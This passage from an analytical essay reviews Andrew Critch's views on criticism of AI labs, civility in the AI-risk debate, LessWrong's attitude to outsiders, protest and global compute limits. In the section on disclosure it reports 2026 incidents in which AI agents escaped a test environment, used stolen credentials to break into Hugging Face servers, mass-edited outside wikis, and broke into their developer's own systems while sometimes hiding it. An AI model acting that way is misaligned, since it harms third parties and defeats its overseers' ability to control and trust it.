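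Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on control of superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI: Exodus* that Leike accused the company of giving the team far too few resources, breaking its public promises of computing power and neglecting safety more widely.

That same month the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Piper wrote that the terms forbade them ever to criticize the company, or even to acknowledge the agreement (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the practice to 2017 at the latest. After the outcry, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. A year earlier, one commenter on Critch's post had guessed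 that safety staff who left OpenAI had signed something like this.

These agreements weaken both of Critch's claims. He had judged OpenAI by comparing its words with its conduct when it was silencing many of the people best placed to notice a mismatch. The criticism of 2023 also can't have taught OpenAI this form of secrecy, because OpenAI had practised it since 2017, and it was criticism in 2024 that made it stop.

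In April 2025, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's planned restructuring, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. In the letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the signatories asked why governance safeguards that Altman had told Congress in 2023 were important had become obstacles by 2024. Critch had praised OpenAI's testimony to Congress.

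The restructuring went ahead that October, on terms more favourable to the nonprofit than those in the original plan. The nonprofit got a 26 percent stake, instead of the 10 to 20 percent first proposed, and a say over safety decisions. The attorneys general also got regular meetings with the board and senior staff.

In 2023, Critch wrote that he would probably find out within a year or two whether he agreed with OpenAI's approach to superintelligence. In a comment on his October 2024 post, he wrote that ChatGPT with GPT-4 had affected the world more than all the technical papers and policy briefings before it. He didn't say there whether he still thought the effect was good.

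### Did criticism make companies say less?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence for Critch's claim about incentives. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It did not reveal that its agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known about the edits for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the edits because the incident resembled ones it had already shared.

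If Reuters is right, criticism of one disclosure led OpenAI to withhold the next. But a group of outside researchers documented the edits anyway, and OpenAI then said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting such incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers later found traces of OpenAI's agents on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

OpenAI also disclosed a good deal under pressure. In a report published in late August, it admitted that AI agents had broken into its own systems and sometimes tried to hide this (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Anthropic made similar admissions, and both companies conceded that the incidents went further than they had first said, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

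By then OpenAI was arguably no longer the most forthcoming lab. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected 24 agent incidents from public sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Twenty-one came from reports Anthropic published with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend heavily on how much each company chooses to publish, so using them to show that Anthropic's models are the most dangerous would be the mistake Critch warned about.

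In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports conflicting reasons. OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. If so, the company had become guarded even with its own investigators.

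The closest thing to a measured trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. OpenAI's score fell 14 points in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Among the six companies in all three editions, it went from second place to second-to-last (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025).

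This looks like the retreat Critch predicted, but the timing fits his explanation poorly, since scores rose in the year after the attacks of spring 2023. The 2025 scores also use new criteria, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and they see little sign of industry-wide pressures. Much of the index also covers matters such as training data and computing power, rather than the frankness about danger that Critch valued.

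The 2024 rise suggests that pressure works when it takes the form of specific requests. The researchers asked companies to report on 100 specific points, and the companies disclosed new information on about 17 of them on average.

### The case for vilifying AI developers

Critch wanted fewer attacks on OpenAI, but Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, wants more moral condemnation of the AI industry. A week after Critch's post, he published *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), in which he predicts a backlash and suggests that it might reduce extinction risk faster than formal regulation could. By 2025 he was asking LessWrong readers why they didn't have the guts to "vilify the AGI leaders", along with the industry's developers, investors and apologists.

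Miller argues from moral psychology that people morally judge other people more than abstract forces such as competition. If somebody says that an industry may kill everyone's children but won't condemn those who work in it, listeners conclude that the speaker doesn't really believe it. He also thinks the polite approach has been tried for long enough. Safety researchers have stayed friendly with AI developers for a decade, and some have joined the companies, yet capabilities keep pulling further ahead of safety. He would welcome developers back if they quit and told the public what they had seen.

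One commenter agreed that the work is evil but objected to calling the workers evil, because it cuts off communication and makes it harder for people to change their minds gradually. Another, who works on capabilities at Anthropic and sees about a 25 percent chance that doing so is a horrible mistake, thought most lab employees were of ordinary or good character. This commenter wanted people to condemn specific acts, such as a company going back on its commitments. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hoped to shame, said the tactic wouldn't work and that the thread's comparisons with Nazis made the researcher less willing to talk.

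Miller also made his case at a conference of national conservatives, where he denounced AI developers as "betrayers of our species". One commenter thought stigma might be a sensible strategy but worried that this framing would lead liberals to support AI simply because conservatives hated it.

Another LessWrong writer proposed treating the labs as enemies while staying cordial and professional with them. The writer thought the community's friendliness had led it to support companies it should have opposed, as when safety researchers joined OpenAI to work on preference learning and so helped it build ChatGPT.

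OpenAI's history supports criticizing specific acts more than it supports Miller's campaign. The company abandoned its exit agreements after people attacked those agreements specifically. Much of what the public learned about its failings came from safety staff who had chosen to work there, such as Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left without signing the non-disparagement terms. Miller would welcome such people once they spoke out, but they would have had nothing to report if stigma had kept them from joining.

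## Would more courtesy and open debate lower the risk?

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch writes that people on both sides of the arguments about AI showed too little empathy, and that this was increasing existential risk along with other problems. He thought this was the most important and neglected issue in AI existential safety at the time. He didn't know what anyone could do about it, except to be more empathetic and encourage others to do the same.

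Critch doesn't explain how a lack of empathy makes extinction more likely. The most likely link is regulation. He thought survival depended mostly on an international effort to control AI, and companies, governments and critics who despise each other will find it harder to agree on one. This is plausible, but his only detailed example is the treatment of one scientist.

### Yann LeCun and his critics

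Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Critch used to find LeCun's views thoughtful even when he disagreed. He often agreed with LeCun that making AI safe would take clear, workable laws as well as technical alignment.

Critch recalled that between about 2015 and 2020 many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. By 2023 Critch thought LeCun's public opinions on AGI and x-risk had become much worse, and he blamed many of LeCun's opponents for lowering the quality of the debate around LeCun. Critch didn't think he had been rude himself, but he regretted not objecting sooner. He worried that the public would treat Altman, Hassabis and Amodei badly too, and that honest discussion with them would suffer.

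One commenter thought this gave LeCun far too much credit, because other people's hostility doesn't excuse someone who repeats bad arguments after others have pointed out their flaws. In a second comment, they tried to work out why Critch's remark had been so upsetting. They feared that people were losing the ability to tell genuine experts from overconfident people with a platform, and wanted anyone who lowered the standard of debate to lose some reputation. They said the same of some safety advocates.

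Another commenter replied that who was to blame and how people should behave now were separate questions, and that Critch was right about the second. Rudeness usually fails to win over the person you are talking to, although sometimes you are trying to win over the audience. This commenter admitted to nearly publishing a much more hostile version of a recent post, until people who read the drafts objected. The commenter now checks for snark before publishing, which is more practical than anything Critch suggested.

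A third commenter asked for examples of public rudeness to LeCun. Nobody in the thread gave any, and Critch's comment history contains no reply. Someone responded to the same passage with an old Facebook post by Yudkowsky that had put off people on the political right for years, but the post wasn't about LeCun. Critch's account of those years therefore rests on his own memory, and outsiders can't check what people wrote in private.

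LeCun has not softened since. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported his view that an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2026 LeCun, who had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called that year's rogue-agent incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed containment. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that later that month in Seoul he opposed slowing AI development and called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

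That last argument is close to the view of laws that Critch once shared with him. But LeCun is now rude about his opponents. He told Forlini that effective altruism, a movement many safety researchers have ties to, was "super toxic", and he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". Critch could say that LeCun is returning the treatment he got. But LeCun may never have believed in the danger and may have lost patience with people who kept warning him about it. No public evidence settles which explanation is right.

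Critch's fear about the other three has mostly not come true, since three years of often harsh criticism have not stopped them from discussing the danger. On 30 November 2026 all of them spoke publicly in favour of limits on AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei wanted Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed an international proposal from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham.

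### What research on rudeness has found

The best large-scale evidence for Critch's idea comes from comment sections. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) analysed 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites. The study paired users who had similar histories and had written comments of similar quality, but readers had voted one comment up and the other down. It then compared the quality of each user's next three comments. A statistical model scored them from the text alone, so that a user's bad reputation couldn't affect the score.

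Cheng and colleagues found that people whose comments had been unpopular went on to write worse ones, posted more often, and voted other people down more in the following week. Upvotes had no clear effect on quality. The researchers suggest that ignoring bad comments might work better than punishing them, since users who got no votes posted less. But safety advocates could hardly have ignored Meta's chief AI scientist. The study also measured how strangers' votes affected a few comments, whereas Critch was describing years of insults from people in the same field.

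Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) tested tone directly in a more recent experiment, *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*. They asked 3,303 people in the United States and Britain to write a political opinion and their reasons for it. A language model then wrote a counterargument, and the researchers randomly varied whether it was respectful, whether it used evidence or emotion, and whether it offered to compromise. They also varied which party, if any, its supposed author belonged to.

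A respectful tone raised the chance of a high-quality reply by nine percentage points, compared with six for evidence and five for willingness to compromise. Disrespectful messages got more disrespectful replies. Respect also made participants more open to other views on the issue, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their political attitudes.

So if LeCun's critics had been kinder, he might have argued better and listened more, but he might well have reached the same conclusions. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues also found that evidence improved replies about as much when the message was disrespectful as when it was respectful. This supports the commenter who wouldn't excuse LeCun, because people can still respond to a good argument from someone who insults them.

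Rudeness may even make an expert more persuasive. In *The Dr. House Effect*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, each with fewer than a hundred students, on a message about skincare. The speaker was either a dermatologist or a teenager's mother, and in the rude version she or he told listeners that being ugly was no reason to neglect their skin. The dermatologist was more persuasive when rude and the mother when polite, although the difference for the mother was too small to be reliable in the third experiment.

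The samples were small, and the participants had no position to defend, unlike people in the AI debate. Rude experts may also have fewer listeners for their next argument, even if they win the current one. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* reports that uncivil tweets made people less interested in hearing more from the politicians who wrote them, even when reader and politician belonged to the same party.

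### Could LessWrong work with outsiders?

Critch had already accused his own community of dismissing other people, in the comments on an essay by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity should at least consider preventing anyone from building it, instead of only trying to build a safe one first. Grace made fun of people who thought they might build a god-like machine and remake the world, but who considered it delusional to try to coordinate a slowdown.

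Since about 2017, Critch had been saying that ordinary people easily understand the case for x-risk, which is that anything smarter than us could outsmart us and cause trouble. He had tried the argument on Uber drivers, academics and people at social events. Yet he felt it was "fraught to even suggest" on LessWrong that outsiders might see the danger and be worth working with. He asked whether the community had discounted outsiders so much that it was planning more drastic actions than it needed to. This worry led him to write his posts on pivotal acts.

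As evidence, Critch pointed to a popular reply by John Wentworth to one of those posts. Wentworth had asked how demonstrations of AI capabilities would get governments to work together to prevent dangerous AI when they hadn't even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, answered that this was the obvious question and that readers had also upvoted Critch's post. Habryka was right about this example, because many votes for an objection don't make the subject taboo.

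Habryka accepted that outsiders could recognise the danger, but he worried about what they would do next, since many people who become convinced that AI is powerful go on to build it. Another commenter added that there are many more ways to make the situation worse than better, and gave OpenAI's original hope of making AGI open source as an example of a well-meant mistake. The commenter also mentioned a survey in which some machine-learning researchers saw a substantial chance that their field would kill everyone, but kept working in it.

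The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had recently collapsed, and a prominent effective altruist turned out to be behind an enormous fraud there. Habryka took this as a reason to trust fewer people, including those in his own movement. Another commenter suspected that members of the movement had little more integrity than other people, and was now more willing to work with outsiders.

A commenter who had worked at OpenAI called Critch's accusation "hyperbolic and unfair", arguing that the whole field of AI governance assumes that outsiders can help. Critch replied that he had meant to defend people like this commenter. He said he had met dozens of people around LessWrong who would see working at OpenAI as a betrayal of the community, and that one or two dozen influential members had called governance work delusional or treated it as such. This surprised a safety researcher in Berkeley, whose colleagues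 there respected governance work. But another commenter said that most people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI had probably caused great harm, and wanted stronger norms against joining such companies.

Critch probably exaggerated when he spoke of the community as a whole, but the hostility he described did appear in the same thread. Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Critch objected when Habryka called views "crazy", and Habryka explained that he had meant the views Critch attributed to him, not Critch's own. Critch hadn't realised this and was relieved, though he still disliked the word. Habryka conceded that LessWrong might be too quick to dismiss views that way. Neither changed his mind about outsiders, but each came away with a better understanding of what the other believed.

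By late 2026, heads of companies and governments were discussing the danger, so Critch was right that outsiders could see it. Habryka's question about what outsiders would do was still open, as Amodei was continuing to ask Congress to require safety measures.

### Protest and democracy

Critch describes himself as "laissez-faire" on protests. He thought late May 2023 was a bad time for them, because AI labs were starting to acknowledge existential risk more openly and protests might discourage the labs. But he didn't want this opinion to make anyone feel silenced. He thinks peaceful protest is often a good response when the public record doesn't adequately answer people's concerns, even if he disagrees with the message or the timing.

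One commenter found Critch's reluctance bizarre, because he was a member of the public too and couldn't "recuse" himself from the debate. The commenter argued that protesters deserve criticism from their peers like anyone else, and that people can welcome many views and tactics while still saying which ones seem mistaken. This is a better account of free speech than Critch's reluctance suggests, and he partly followed it by publishing his opinion of the protests' timing. He could have given protesters his full reasons and left them to decide.

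Critch called himself "bullish" on democratic processes for deciding how people should use AI and how much risk to accept, yet he expected humanity to go extinct with about 80 percent probability. Another commenter was puzzled and asked whether he simply thought the alternatives were worse. Critch said yes, "specifically worse even in terms of probability of human extinction".

The two views are consistent. A doctor can expect a treatment to fail four times out of five and still prefer it to every other treatment. But "bullish" was a misleading word, because it normally means expecting success. The commenter then asked why the alternatives were worse, and whether Critch expected to be able to impose his views or was appealing to people who might be. Critch's comment history shows no reply.

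Critch partly answers this in his writing on pivotal acts, where he argues that a lab that plans to impose its will frightens its rivals into racing. That is an argument against a private takeover, but it doesn't show that open public debate would work better than, for instance, a treaty that a few governments negotiate quietly.

### His best guess at a solution

The same commenter asked if Critch had a "success story", an account of how humanity might avoid a multipolar failure. Critch said he did not, but offered a guess. The most complete technical plan he knew of was David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for checking an AI system's plans mathematically against a model of the world before anyone carries them out. It would need global limits on computing power, along with record-keeping and audits. Critch had co-written an article on such audits, and was pleased that Jason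 Matheny of the research organisation RAND had recommended using computing thresholds to trigger government oversight.

He then went much further, suggesting that the world probably needs rules or social norms for all computing, including what human brains do, although brains would get special treatment. Ideally, a new theory combining information theory, computational complexity and thermodynamics would show where to set the limits. These would leave people free to think and to use AI, but prevent anyone from destroying civilisation. They would also have to be acceptable enough for most of the world to adopt them and keep bargaining over them. He called this a guess, "and not an optimistic one".

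This gives empathy a clear purpose, because rules that reach so far into people's lives would need extraordinary trust. Yudkowsky's earlier objection to the "AI immune system" also applies. Broad agreement would reduce the number of countries that refused to take part, but Critch doesn't say who would coerce the rest or how.

Two commenters thought AI might help. One saw at least a 30 percent chance that systems weaker than AGI would solve the necessary coordination problems, for example by making low-risk options obvious to the people in charge. The commenter who had asked for a success story wondered why people with safe AGI couldn't ask it how companies and countries should bargain, and thought this would fail only if AGI were bad at partly philosophical problems like this. Critch's comment history shows no answer to this either, but his production web story suggests one, because the companies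 in it have already told their obedient AI to act without checking in.
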